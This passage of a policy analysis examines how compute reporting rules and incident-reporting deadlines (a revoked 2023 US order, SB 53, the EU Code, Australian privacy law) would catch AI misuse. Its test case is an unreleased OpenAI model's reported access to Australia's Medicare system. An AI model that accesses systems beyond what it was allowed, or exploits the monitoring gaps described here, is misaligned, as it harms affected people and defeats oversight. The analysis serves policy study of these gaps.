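Records of computing use might provide that first sign. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, who held the resulting weights, and how those weights were protected. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to complete such a training run in about 12 days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the order were still in force, officials would probably have a list of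 the models that companies had trained but not released.

Such records are much better at revealing training runs than at revealing experiments. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations to produce one token, so a test in which it writes a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is one fifty-thousandth of the computing in a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and it would be easy to miss among a company's other work. To find a forbidden hacking test, investigators would need detailed logs of which model ran where and with what tools.

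### The Medicare incident as a test

An incident in Australia gives some idea of how these rules would work. It involved access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government was not told until September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

Going by these dates, the government learned of the access at least nine weeks after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know for at least the first month. None of the reporting deadlines would have shortened this part of the delay, because they start when the developer discovers the incident, or later.

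OpenAI then took between one and 60 days to inform the government, depending on the exact dates. SB 53 sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents, but it may not have required a report in this case. Access to a health insurance system counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms or involves the kind of deception described above. A report would also have gone to California officials, who have no duty to pass it on to Australia.

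The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks fits the facts better. But reports under the Code go to European officials, and it's doubtful that the AI Act would apply if the model was unreleased and neither the developer's staff nor the victims were in the EU.

Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to notify people of a serious breach, but an organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. OpenAI could therefore have known about the access while the organisation with the clearest legal duty to report it was unaware. Requiring developers to promptly warn any organisation their models have affected, wherever it is, would address this, but only if the developer noticed the incident.
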